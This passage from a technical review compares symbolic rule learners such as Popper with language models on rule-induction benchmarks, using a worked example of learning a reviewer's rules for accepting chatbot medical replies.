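reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), cites_source(X), from_clinician(X).
```

But the number of literals in a rule depends on the available predicates. Suppose the records had a field called `matched`, which is true when a clinician gets a source or a layperson doesn't. Rule D would then have only three literals, `reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), matched(X)`. A learner that prefers short rules would choose it over rule C.

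In English, length is a worse guide. Rule C has ten words ("gives a dose without a source, unless a clinician asked") and rule D has twelve. "Reject unsafe advice" is shorter than either, but only because it leaves the reader to decide what is unsafe.

### Reading the rule

Testing misses some faults because no example would expose them. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. In the ALBI system, a language model proposes logic programs and Prolog tests them. The system solved all 30 of its benchmark tasks, including Andersen's analysis, a standard method for working out which memory locations each pointer in a computer program may refer to.

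The task had no negative examples, which would show a pointer that definitely does not refer to a location. Every program is therefore consistent, including one that lets every pointer refer to everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the four correct textbook rules on its first attempt. GPT-5.4 Pro also had a correct rule, but ALBI then prompts the model to simplify its program and keeps the simpler version if it still passes. The simplification made the rule incorrect, but it still passed every test.

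Popper's program for the same task also passed, but it relied on coincidental patterns in the facts. Benterki and colleagues judge that it would fail on larger programs.

The reviewer would face the same problem if they recorded only the rejected replies. With e1, e2 and e7 alone, "reject everything" is complete, consistent and shorter than rule C. Batzoglou's main test was less prone to this problem because it treated every unlabelled object as a negative example. A formula missing a necessary condition would usually match an object it shouldn't.

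Someone who knows pointer analysis can notice a missing condition by reading the rules. Reading rule D also gives reason to doubt it, because it is hard to see why adding a source would make a dose less acceptable to a clinician.

However, a reader can only judge whether the rule seems sensible. Perhaps the chatbot cites nothing but patient leaflets, and the reviewer rejects replies that send clinicians to them. Rule D would then describe a real policy, and a reader who dismissed it as absurd would be wrong. A reader could also easily accept a wrong rule because it seems sensible. The rival rule from the first section, which excuses an unsourced dose to a clinician only if the reply is short, sounds reasonable because busy professionals might want short reminders without references.

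### Whether two readers apply it alike

The service needs to check whether an English rule means the same thing to everyone who applies it before asking whether the rule is right. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study that turned people's preferences into a set of written principles called a constitution. Different interpreters of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time, and the study concluded that principles can only be evaluated together with their interpreters.

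If each judgement was a choice between two equally likely options, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.46. A rule about doses and sources is more concrete than most principles, so readers would probably agree on it more often. But if they disagreed on even 5% of replies, that would hide the 1% on which rules C and D differ.

Models can also disagree with a human annotator about simple categories. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) had 12 models judge whether groups of things fitted a category such as "animal" or "food", and whether another player had guessed the category correctly. Agreement with a human annotator, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B judging guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat on both kinds of judgement.

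*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows from law two ways to reduce disagreement about whether a reply complies with a rule. Several language-model judges answer yes or no, and a program measures their disagreement by the entropy of their answers, in bits. The entropy is 0 if all the judges agree, 0.72 if they split eight to two, and 1 if they split evenly. The first method shows a model the replies with the most disagreement and has it rewrite the rule. The second keeps the rule and gives every judge the same strategy for interpreting it.

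Either remedy might make the judges agree on a reading the reviewer never intended, so the service would still need to compare the judges with people.

### Choosing the case to ask about

None of these checks settles the choice between rules C and D. Asking the reviewer one question about a clinician who gets a dose with a source would settle it.

Information gain measures how useful a question is likely to be. Start with the entropy of the surviving rules, where pᵢ is the probability of rule i:

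H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability. If rules C and D are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. After the reviewer labels a reply that gives a clinician a sourced dose, only one rule is left and the entropy is 0, so the gain is 1 bit. Labeling more replies like e1 has a gain of 0, however many there are, because both rules reject them.

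A reviewer who makes a slip on 5% of replies gives less information. The gain from the good question falls to 0.71 bits.

Suppose the rival rule is also a candidate, with rule C at a probability of 50% and the other two rules at 25% each. H is then 1.5 bits.

| Reply to ask about | Rule C | Rule D | Rival rule | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson, dose, no source, long | reject | reject | reject | 0 |
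| Clinician, dose, source, long | accept | reject | accept | 0.81 bits |
| Clinician, dose, no source, long | accept | accept | reject | 0.81 bits |

No single reply distinguishes all three rules. If the reviewer accepts the sourced dose, rule D is eliminated, and the third reply in the table then distinguishes rule C from the rival.

A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit. If all 512 rules that fit the eight replies were equally likely, H would be 9 bits and the reviewer would have to label all nine missing combinations. The reviewer can label fewer only if some rules are more plausible than others to begin with.

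### A language model as the source of rival rules

Chan and Cotterell automated this for Python programs, with a language model supplying both the candidates and their initial probabilities. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of inputs, without labels.
2. Have the model write many programs that fit the starting examples, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on the whole sample.
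3. Ask for the right output on the input with the highest expected gain.
4. Discard the programs that got it wrong, and have the model write new ones if too few remain.
5. Stop when one group holds more than half of the probability, and return a program from it.

The first step reduces the reviewer's work. To find rare disagreements between rules, the service could run them on thousands of old replies, and the reviewer would have to label only the few that the program selects. Chan and Cotterell also prove a limit on the number of questions. If the true rule's group starts with a probability of 1%, and no answer is ever more than 75% predictable, the algorithm stops after at most 14 questions.

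Experiments on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, compared the algorithm with the benchmark's own method, which lets the model choose its questions and stop when it is confident. The experiments used six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. With ten starting examples, the algorithm raised accuracy from 11.3% to 33.2% for Olmo3-7B and from 29.9% to 41.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, but lowered it from 26.4% to 22.6% for Ministral-8B. With one starting example, it reduced the average number of examples Qwen2.5-7B needed from 19.5 to 9.0 and also improved the model's accuracy.

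Choosing questions by information gain mainly let the runs end after fewer questions, with about the same final accuracy. Each answer was guaranteed to provide 0.70 to 0.99 bits on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 when the algorithm chose inputs at random or for variety.

The models' overconfidence was one limit on accuracy. The group with the highest initial probability was right far less often than that probability implied. If a wrong group starts with a high probability and happens to agree with every answer, the algorithm returns it.

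In the earlier Bayes' rule example with the eight replies, rule C had a probability of 62%, so this algorithm would have stopped without asking any questions. A health service should set a stricter limit than one half, though that won't help much if the model assigns the wrong rule a probability of 99%.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a language model to invent possible experiments, so they don't need a ready-made pool of inputs. Their program picks the experiment with the highest expected gain across the rules it is keeping. They tested it on Zendo, a game in which players build structures from coloured shapes and learn whether each one follows a hidden rule. After seven experiments, the program's predictions about new structures resembled people's more closely than those of a Bayesian learner designed for that dataset. This is evidence that the method works in a human-like way, but not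 that it finds the most accurate rules.

They also used it as a shopping assistant that asks customers questions in English. No program could check whether an answer fitted a product, so a language model judged the fit. The assistant asked more informative questions than a model with ordinary prompts and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted. A service could use the same approach for rules about tone, but the calculated gain would depend on how the model interprets each rule. The model might predict that two rules give different results for a reply when the reviewer would see no difference.

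### Testing only the cases that a rule rejects

People and language models that choose their own tests often pick cases that can't show their guessed rule is wrong. In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. These triples always fit, because the real rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement.

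Such tests failed because the guess was narrower than the truth. If the guess is too broad, testing cases that fit it is the right thing to do. For the chatbot, a rule that is too narrow rejects too few replies:

| Rule the service uses | Reviewer's actual rule | The service's rule is | Replies that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C | Rule D | too narrow | only some that rule C accepts |
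| Rule B | Rule C | too broad | only some that rule B rejects |
| Rule B | Rule D | partly both | some of either kind |

A service that rechecks only rejected replies, perhaps because those cause the complaints, could therefore use rule C for years without discovering that the reviewer's rule was D.

FALSIFYBENCH tests models on the first of these situations. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a bird and a tarsier, and must discover that the hidden category is "animal". The natural first guess is narrower, such as "vertebrate". The player has 20 turns to propose other groups of items or guess the category.

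GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of the 100 games, the best result, and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of its tests to fit its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, those with a higher share of such tests tended to win fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78). Stronger models differ in many other ways, so this correlation alone doesn't show that better testing caused the wins. Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same pattern in a game-by-game analysis that accounted for differences between models, which makes that explanation more likely.

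Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, provide more direct evidence because they changed how models tested their guesses. On number puzzles like Wason's, they tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and try a triple with the opposite property. The other tells it to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't.

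These prompts raised the average success rate of the six models that reason before they answer from 42% to 56%. The average for the other five rose less with the first prompt, from 19% to 25%, and fell to 13% with the second. The prompts also change how a model reasons about the puzzle in general, so better tests may not explain the whole gain.

A program that picks questions by information gain can ask about an accepted reply as readily as a rejected one, but it needs at least two rules to compare. If it has only rule C, every question has a gain of zero. Someone must then propose another rule or have the reviewer label a random sample of the replies that rule C accepts.

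## Comparing the two kinds of learner on the same problems

Popper and a language model can both find rule C from the eight replies, so those replies can't show which kind of learner is better. Researchers have compared the two on harder problems, but nearly every comparison gives one side an advantage, often by accident.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Five things should be the same for both learners. The second column gives examples from the eight replies.

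| What to hold equal | How a difference could tilt the result |
|---|---|
| Examples | A learner that never sees e4 has no reason to make an exception for clinicians. |
| Background knowledge | Popper knows only the recorded facts. A language model also knows what clinicians do, and a name like from_clinician lets it use that knowledge. |
| Declared rule space | If the user tells Popper to use exactly three of its four predicates, it has only four rules to test. A model may have no such limit, but it may also use predicates that Popper lacks. |
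| Time and computing power | One learner may run for seconds on a laptop and the other for minutes in a data centre. |
| Access to a verifier | Popper tests every candidate. If it had to answer with its first one, it could return rule A. A model that gets a single attempt is in that position. |

Researchers should also score both learners on new examples.

The result also depends on which symbolic learner is used. The image-based system in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* normally uses Metagol and usually finishes its search within 10 seconds. Replacing Metagol with Popper and changing nothing else made the results worse. ILASP couldn't finish within the five-minute limit for each problem. The paper attributes Metagol's better performance to its templates, which give it more information about the form of the right rule.

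Even a single system can give different answers to the same problem. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of rule learning for robots, ran Popper 29,045 times, averaging one second per run. A later check showed that Popper's choice between equally good programs depended on a random seed in Python, which the main experiment hadn't fixed. If both layperson and weekday were predicates for the eight replies, the rule the service gets could depend on such a seed.

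Few researchers match every condition when they compare the two kinds of learner. Batzoglou, for example, ran two solver-based systems on his first-order formulas but called them reference points instead of matched controls, because their search spaces and computing power differed from those of his own system.

### Popper against GPT-4o on noisy relations

Gandarela, Carvalho and Freitas (2024), in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, gave language models a verifier and ran Popper on the same data. They tested GPT-4o and four smaller or older models on 105 synthetic datasets. A program generated each dataset from hidden rules. Depending on the type of rules, the datasets averaged 54 to 68 background facts, 17 to 34 positive examples and 3 to 9 negative ones. Predicates had names such as p3, so the models could not infer their meaning from the names.

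The simplest type of problem is a chain, in which the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another. Rules about chatbot replies could form a chain like this:

```
reject(X) :- cites(X, Y), unreliable(Y).
unreliable(Y) :- published_by(Y, Z), discredited(Z).
discredited(Z) :- owned_by(Z, W), fined(W).
```

In a more complex type called RDG (rooted directed graph), a rule can depend on the conclusions of several other rules. Further types add recursion or several alternative rules for the same conclusion.

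Each language model wrote a Prolog program. A Prolog engine returned the program's scores and the examples it got wrong, and the model could then revise the program. Gandarela and colleagues allowed four rounds and kept the most accurate program. Popper ran with solvers that let it tolerate noise, and with time limits from 10 to 800 seconds. The final scores came from separate test sets.

Popper was most reliable on chains, where no model outperformed it across the three noise levels. Gandarela and colleagues conclude that long chains of relations are harder for language models than complicated rule structures. Across all types, the larger models' F1 scores differed from Popper's by about 0.25 on average, sometimes in the models' favour. The models compared best with Popper when noise was high. The researchers call this performance competitive, which seems too favourable for an average difference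 of a quarter of the F1 scale.

Noise also sharply lowered the models' scores. On RDG problems, GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.75 at the lowest noise level to 0.22 at the highest, and GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B fell from about 0.6 to zero. More rounds of feedback didn't solve the problem, since scores sometimes fell after a revision and didn't improve significantly overall after the third round. GPT-4o always wrote valid Prolog, so its errors were in the logic, such as using predicates that didn't exist in the data.

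This comparison does well on three of the five conditions, because both sides had the same examples, the same facts and a way to test their programs. It does worse on the rule space, because the researchers deleted recursive rules from the models' programs before scoring them, although four of the seven problem types involve recursion. A correct program for one of those types would therefore have been incomplete when it was scored.

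The running times aren't comparable either. The models answered about a thousand times faster than Popper, but GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. Gandarela and colleagues warn against treating the difference as a measure of efficiency.

The fall from 0.75 to 0.22 is also hard to interpret. Noise in this study combines irrelevant or deleted facts, missing conclusions and a less complete description of the world, which the researchers raised together. Each average covers only five datasets. RDG datasets had on average about 19 positive examples and 4 negative ones. A program that accepted everything would have an F1 score of about 0.90 on that mix, so even 0.75 was a poor result if the test sets were similar.

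### Rules about trains, graded by running them

Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, tested newer models on a much larger set of problems. Their benchmark, SLR-Bench, uses the old ILP puzzle about telling eastbound trains from westbound ones. Each train consists of cars with properties such as colour, length and load, and the model must write one Prolog rule that picks out the eastbound trains. For example, this rule says that an eastbound train has a long car:

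```
eastbound(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), car_len(Car, long).
```

The benchmark has about 19,000 puzzles in 20 levels, with five levels in each tier. The number of conditions doesn't include has_car.

| Tier | Levels | Cars per train | Example trains | Conditions in the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1–5 | 1–2 | 2–6 | 1–2 |
| Easy | 6–10 | 2–3 | 6–12 | 1–3 |
| Medium | 11–15 | 2–6 | 14–22 | 2–5 |
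| Hard | 16–20 | 5–6 | 24–32 | 4–5 |

From level 6, a language model helped write 30% of the hidden rules, to add features such as counting and recursion.

A Prolog engine grades each answer by running it. A rule passes if it classifies all the example trains correctly, even if it differs from the hidden rule. This avoids penalising a correct rule for unusual wording, but a rule that fits by coincidence also passes.

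The models had one attempt at each of 1,000 test puzzles. These are the percentages solved and the total cost for some of them:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 | $207 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 | $103 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 99 | 83 | 63 | 38 | $28 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 97 | 71 | 20 | 7 | $4 |
| o1 | 92 | 89 | 41 | 15 | $365 |
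| GPT-4.5 preview | 94 | 47 | 5 | 1 | $576 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 | $20 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 | $0.14 |

Reasoning helped far more than size or price. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive model and solved almost no medium puzzles, whereas GPT-5-mini went from 20% to 63% on them when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning doesn't always help, though, since o4-mini dropped from 52% to 40% on the medium puzzles at its highest reasoning setting.

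Only 80% of o3's answers were valid Prolog, but it solved about 78% of the puzzles, so nearly every valid rule it wrote was right. A program that simply rejected malformed rules and asked again might have raised its score considerably. GPT-5's failures were mostly valid but incorrect rules, since 98% of its answers were valid but only 77% were right.

By the five conditions, this leaderboard can't show which kind of learner is better, because it includes no symbolic learner and the models had no verifier.

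In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of learner on SLR-Bench. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in two ways. In the first, the model made up to 32 separate attempts, and the grader picked the best. In the second, it had up to 32 rounds and received feedback on its latest rule after each one. The symbolic solver was a Python program that searches for rules without calling a language model.

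| Learner | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best of 32 attempts | 100 | 100 | 57.6 | 17.2 | $17.88 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 32 rounds of feedback | 100 | 99.6 | 84.4 | 34.4 | $17.43 |
| Symbolic solver | 100 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 46.8 | $4.01 |

Feedback from a verifier doubled the model's score on the hard puzzles for about the same cost. This is good evidence that testing a model without a verifier greatly understates what it can do with repeated feedback.

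The symbolic solver did worse than the model with feedback on the easy and medium puzzles but better on the hard ones, where it did as well as GPT-5's single attempts. Building the solver cost $4.01 once, and running it on more puzzles adds no model costs.

However, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the solver after studying about 100 records of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on puzzles from the benchmark. Unlike a general ILP system such as Popper, the solver therefore had help from two language models and from some of the puzzles. A second solver, written by a smaller model, reached only 37.2% on the hard tier, so the quality of the solver depends heavily on what wrote it.

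Naik and colleagues got similar results on a second benchmark, where a learner must find a sequence of 2 to 20 text replacements. The best of 32 attempts by gpt-oss-120b solved 68.4% of the problems, compared with 69.7% and 74.7% for two solvers. A coding agent wrote the better solver using the reasoning records. Without them, the same agent wrote a solver that solved only 24.8%.

On the train puzzles, the rules that passed were on average shorter than the hidden rules. Naik and colleagues attribute this to shorter ways of writing the same rule. Nobody tested the rules on new trains, so some may instead fit only the example trains.

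Small models do poorly in other comparisons too. In *CRAFT*, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote rules that were mostly too narrow. In new situations, the model scored 0.235 below a reference learner, while Popper scored 0.075 below the same learner. The two gaps come from different sets of test sites, so the difference between them is approximate.

Large models still fail on complicated rules in images. According to *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), GPT-5 found correct and complete rules for pictures that contain a red object or a triangle, but its rule about two pairs of objects had low precision and recall.

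### Functions that an algorithm is certain to learn

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares language models against a mathematical guarantee instead of a running system. It uses three classes of functions for which a known algorithm always finds the right answer in a reasonable time if given certain examples.

One of these is the class of input strictly local (ISL) functions. Such a function processes a string one character at a time, and its output for each character depends only on that character and the k − 1 characters before it in the input. Suppose k is 3 and the strings contain only the letters a and b. One ISL function changes b to a whenever "ba" comes immediately before it, so "bab" becomes "baa".

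To learn this function, an algorithm needs the outputs for every string of up to three letters. There are 15 such strings, including the empty one, and only "bab" changes. The functions in the benchmark only replace or delete single characters, so the algorithm can work with a lookup table:

1. It compares each string with the same string minus its last letter. The output for "ba" is "ba" and the output for "bab" is "baa", so a b that follows "ba" must become an a.
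2. It records this result for every combination of a letter and the letters before it.
3. For a new string, it goes through the letters in order and looks each one up. It turns "bbabb" into "bbaab", because only the second-to-last b follows "ba".

The algorithm never has to guess a rule, and the table is right for strings of any length. The other two classes are similar, except that each change depends on nearby characters in the output, either those before it (L-OSL) or those after it (R-OSL).

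The main test used ten functions from each class, each with three rules. The strings used a four-letter alphabet, and k was 4. There are 340 non-empty strings of up to four letters, and the models were given twice the necessary number of examples, or about 680. The prompt also included the function's class, the value of k and the alphabet. The models reasoned step by step, then wrote down the rules.

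| Model | Hidden ISL rules found | All examples right, ISL | All examples right, L-OSL | All examples right, R-OSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| o1-mini | 37% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last three columns, a single error in about 680 examples counts as failure. The first column shows that o3-mini found 22 of the 30 hidden ISL rules, which is better than its score of 10% suggests. But about 40% of the rules it wrote were wrong, and one wrong rule can make a whole answer fail.

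A larger k made the problems much harder, while a larger alphabet had less effect. Extra examples lowered the models' scores but do not harm the algorithm, which already has everything it needs.

The models and the algorithm were given the same examples and declared rule space, but the other conditions were unfair to the models. The models had one attempt and no verifier, and they had to keep track of hundreds of strings in text, which a lookup table does well. A model that could run Python might write the algorithm itself and get everything right.

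Hua and colleagues anticipated this and made two other versions of the benchmark. One hides the class and the value of k, and the other uses a class of functions that no known algorithm can reliably learn from a finite number of examples. The main results are therefore evidence that models up to early 2025 were bad at this kind of bookkeeping without tools, but a developer can't infer much from them about a current model with a code interpreter.

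### ALBI: Popper's loop with a language model inside

The most direct comparison changes only one part of Popper. In ALBI, Benterki and colleagues replaced the solver that generates Popper's candidates with a language model, and kept Prolog to test them. The loop works like this:

1. The model receives the predicates it may use, all the background knowledge and all the examples. It writes three programs: a simple one, a more specific one and one with a different structure.
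2. Prolog runs all three on every example, and ALBI picks the one with the highest score.
3. If that program is complete and consistent, ALBI asks the model for simpler versions in up to three more rounds and keeps the simplest one that still passes.
4. If the program covers no negative examples but misses some positive ones, ALBI keeps the clauses that work and starts again on the positives that are left.
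5. If the program covers a negative example, ALBI reports the mistakes to the model in words and asks for three new programs.

ALBI stops after 20 rounds if it hasn't found an answer. It scores the programs as follows:

- no negative examples covered: score = 100 + the percentage of positive examples covered, rounded down;
- some negative examples covered: score = F1 ÷ (1 + the number of negative examples covered).

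On the eight replies, rule A scores 0.25, rule B scores 0.43 and rule C scores 200. The rule "reject a long reply that gives a dose without a source" misses e7 but covers no accepted reply, so it scores 166. If the model wrote this rule and rule B in the same round, ALBI would keep the incomplete rule and look for a second one to cover e7. It might end up with two rules when rule C alone would be enough, unless the model replaced them with rule C in the simplification step.

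Benterki and colleagues ran ALBI with three frontier models on 30 standard tasks from Popper's collection. Ten tasks were about writing small programs, nine about the rules of games, three about the Zendo puzzle and three about robots, and five were a mixture. Popper's time limit was 1,200 seconds per task.

| System | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with scrambled names |
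|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 100% | 6.8 | 82 seconds | not tested |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 1.7 | 334 seconds | 2.6 |
| ALBI with GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds | 1.9 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 1.5 | 398 seconds | 2.5 |

The models seem to need far fewer rounds than Popper, but their advantage is much smaller when measured by programs tested. ALBI, with three programs per round, tested about four to five programs per task, compared with about seven for Popper if it tested one per round.

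One very slow task raises Popper's average time. Popper spent 1,186 seconds on a puzzle called 1d_flip, almost half of its total for all 30 tasks, and averaged about 44 seconds on the other 29. All three models solved 1d_flip in one or two rounds. If the time limit had been 20 seconds shorter, Popper would have failed this task and there would have been no tie.

The two kinds of learner also searched different rule spaces. Popper received its usual language bias, including limits on program size, whereas ALBI received only the list of predicates and how to use them. Benterki and colleagues describe this as a disadvantage for the language models.

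But the models also used features of Prolog that nobody had declared. On one Zendo task, ALBI used a test for whether two things are different and finished in 4 rounds, while Popper, which had no such test, took 26. In nine of the ten programming tasks, GPT-5.4 Pro used Prolog's built-in list notation, where Popper had to use separate predicates for a list's first element and its remainder. This is partly why GPT-5.4 Pro's programs had the fewest literals.

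### Scrambling the names

A language model can infer a lot about which rules are likely from a predicate name such as parent. To find out how much the models relied on these names, Benterki and colleagues gave them each task again with every predicate name replaced by a code such as p1. They didn't rerun Popper because it doesn't use the meaning of names.

For the eight replies, the test would turn rule C into something like this:

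```
p0(X) :- p1(X), p2(X), p3(X).
```

A model could no longer guess that clinicians might be an exception. It would have to find the rule by comparing the replies.

With scrambled names, all three models still solved every task but needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rounds. The share of tasks that took more than one round rose from 40% to 57%. The effect was largest on the hardest tasks. The Zendo task mentioned above took 11 to 17 rounds, compared with 1 to 7 with the original names.

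Benterki and colleagues take this as evidence that the models infer the rules. It is weaker evidence that the models aren't recalling them from training, because Popper's tasks are public and many are textbook exercises, such as checking whether a list contains an element. A model trained on the usual solution can recognise its structure even when the names are changed.

*DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing programs in a relative of Prolog, has the same difficulty. It uses renamed predicates and new facts, but the paper concedes that its check for leaked solutions can't rule out that a model is recalling a program's structure. The paper also argues that knowing the usual form of a standard program is ordinary competence. That is reasonable for a developer who wants standard programs, but a health service with an unusual policy needs a model that can find rules it has never seen.

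### What a tie at 100% cannot show

When every system gets full marks, the tasks are too easy to rank the systems. There are also only 30 tasks. A system that solves 95% of such tasks in the long run has a 21% chance of solving all 30 (0.95³⁰), so the test could easily miss real differences of several percentage points.

The tasks also favour Popper because they come from its own collection, which consists of problems that an ILP system can express and usually solve. Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that this choice partly explains the 100% scores. A more informative comparison would include problems with too many predicates for Popper to search, where a language model's training might help, and problems with unfamiliar rules, where it might not.

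None of the examples had wrong labels either. Newer versions of Popper can accept a rule that gets some examples wrong if it is shorter, but ALBI requires a rule that fits every example, so a single wrong label from the reviewer could make it run for all 20 rounds.

Finally, "solved" means that a program fitted the examples it was given, which the wrong programs in the Andersen case also did. Without testing the programs on new examples, we can't tell whether the four systems found equally good rules.

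SLR-Bench's generator could provide most of what existing comparisons lack, since it can produce new puzzles of any size, and each puzzle's hidden rule can label more trains for testing. A fairer test would run Popper and a current language model on these puzzles with scrambled names, some wrong labels and the same budget, and let both test their candidate rules.

### Who leads on what

No one has run such a test yet, and in the existing results, which kind of learner does better depends on the kind of problem. The results on chains and string functions are for language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do much better.

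| Problem or measure | Leader | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of relations | Popper | No model outperformed it across the three noise levels | Gandarela and colleagues |
| Noisy relational data overall | Unclear | Larger models differed from Popper by about 0.25 in F1, in either direction | Gandarela and colleagues |
| Easy and medium train puzzles | Language model with feedback | 99.6% and 84.4%, against 78.4% and 48.4% for a symbolic solver | Naik and colleagues |
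| Hard train puzzles | Symbolic solver, level with GPT-5 | 46.8%, against 46% for GPT-5 in one attempt and 34.4% for gpt-oss-120b with feedback | Naik and colleagues |
| String functions with enough examples | Known algorithm | Certain success, against 10% to 30% for o3-mini without tools | Hua and colleagues |
| Popper's standard tasks | Tie | 100% for Popper and for all three models | Benterki and colleagues |
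| Speed on those tasks | Popper | 82 seconds, against 334 to 1,632 | Benterki and colleagues |
| Fewest limits to declare | Language model | Same success from the list of predicates alone | Benterki and colleagues |

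## Combining a language model with a symbolic learner or verifier

Neither kind of learner was best on every problem, so it makes sense to combine them. In ALBI, Benterki and colleagues replaced Popper's candidate generator with a language model, but this removed Popper's guarantee of returning a smallest correct rule. The table lists other ways to combine them.

| Arrangement | What the language model does | What the program does | When it is likely to pay |
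|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and repair | Writes a rule, and later rewrites it | Finds every mistake and edits the rule | The model gets close but is rarely exact |
| Solver first | Takes the problems that are left | Searches a declared space of rules | Someone can guess the form of the rule |
| Predicate invention | Defines new predicates | Tests them, then learns a rule with them | The facts are there, but no predicate expresses the concept |
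| Checked reasoning | Works through a case step by step | Compares each step with a table of rules | The rules are known and each case takes many steps |
| Algorithmic debugging | Judges which step is wrong and rewrites it | Runs the program and records every step | The program is long and a wrong output gives few clues |

### Repairing the model's rule

Hypothesis Frontier, Batzoglou's system, works on his INDUCTION benchmark, where one logical formula must pick out the labelled objects in every small world. The system goes through these steps:

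1. The model reads the labelled worlds and writes a formula.
2. A program evaluates the formula on every object and lists the false positives and false negatives.
3. If there are mistakes, the program tries many small changes. It keeps a changed formula only if it makes fewer mistakes, or makes equally many and is simpler.
4. If there are no mistakes, the program tries to shorten the formula. It accepts a shorter version only if every training object keeps the same label.
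5. The program ranks all the formulas so far, first by mistakes and then by length. The best one is called the frontier.
6. The model receives the problem again, along with its first formula, the frontier and the objects that the frontier gets wrong. It writes a new formula, and the cycle continues for at most six model calls.

With the ranking, a bad later attempt can't undo earlier progress. The basic refinement loop can lose progress because it passes on the best rule from the latest round, even if an earlier round had a better one.

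Some of the changes in step 3 delete or loosen parts of the formula. Others attach new conditions, chosen according to the type of mistake. If φ is the current formula, a restrictor r removes false positives and an expansion e adds missing cases:

φ ∧ r,  φ ∨ e,  (φ ∧ r) ∨ e,  (φ ∨ e) ∧ r

The signs ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". Rule B needs only the first pattern. Its one mistake is the false positive e4, so the program looks for a restrictor that excludes e4 and keeps e1, e2 and e7.

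| Condition added to rule B | Rejected replies it still covers | Covers e4? | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | e1, e2, e7 | yes | 1 |
| the reply is short | e7 | yes | 3 |
| the reply is long | e1, e2 | no | 1 |
| a layperson asked | e1, e2, e7 | no | 0 |

Adding "a layperson asked" turns rule B into rule C without another call to the model. The program chooses this condition only because it removes the mistake, and the coincidental condition "weekday" from the Popper example would remove it equally well.

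Most repairs on the benchmark leave some mistakes. In one run, Grok 4.3 began with a formula that had 7 false positives and 10 false negatives. The benchmark's predicates are meaningless letters, but if S meant "cites" and P meant "withdrawn", the formula would mean that x cites something withdrawn. The program changed it to mean that x cites something that cites something withdrawn, which left 3 false negatives. Given this formula and its mistakes, Grok 4.3 then replaced "withdrawn" with the equivalent of "withdrawn or disputed", and the new formula had no mistakes.

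### How much the repairs gained

Batzoglou compared Hypothesis Frontier with a control in which the same model received the original prompt up to six times and a program kept the best formula. Hypothesis Frontier fitted more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points, and used fewer model calls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of the nine.

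Three of the comparisons used 300 problems and found gains of 16 to 19 points. The other six used 64 particularly hard problems. The table gives the percentage of these 64 problems on which the final formula fitted every training world, and the percentage on which it was also exact on every new (holdout) world.

| Model | Fits, repeated prompts | Fits, Hypothesis Frontier | Exact on holdouts, repeated prompts | Exact on holdouts, Hypothesis Frontier |
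|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1 | 89.1 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2 | 81.2 | 28.1 | 32.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.5 | 51.6 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0 | 34.4 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8 | 34.4 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.9 | 28.1 | 18.8 | 20.3 |

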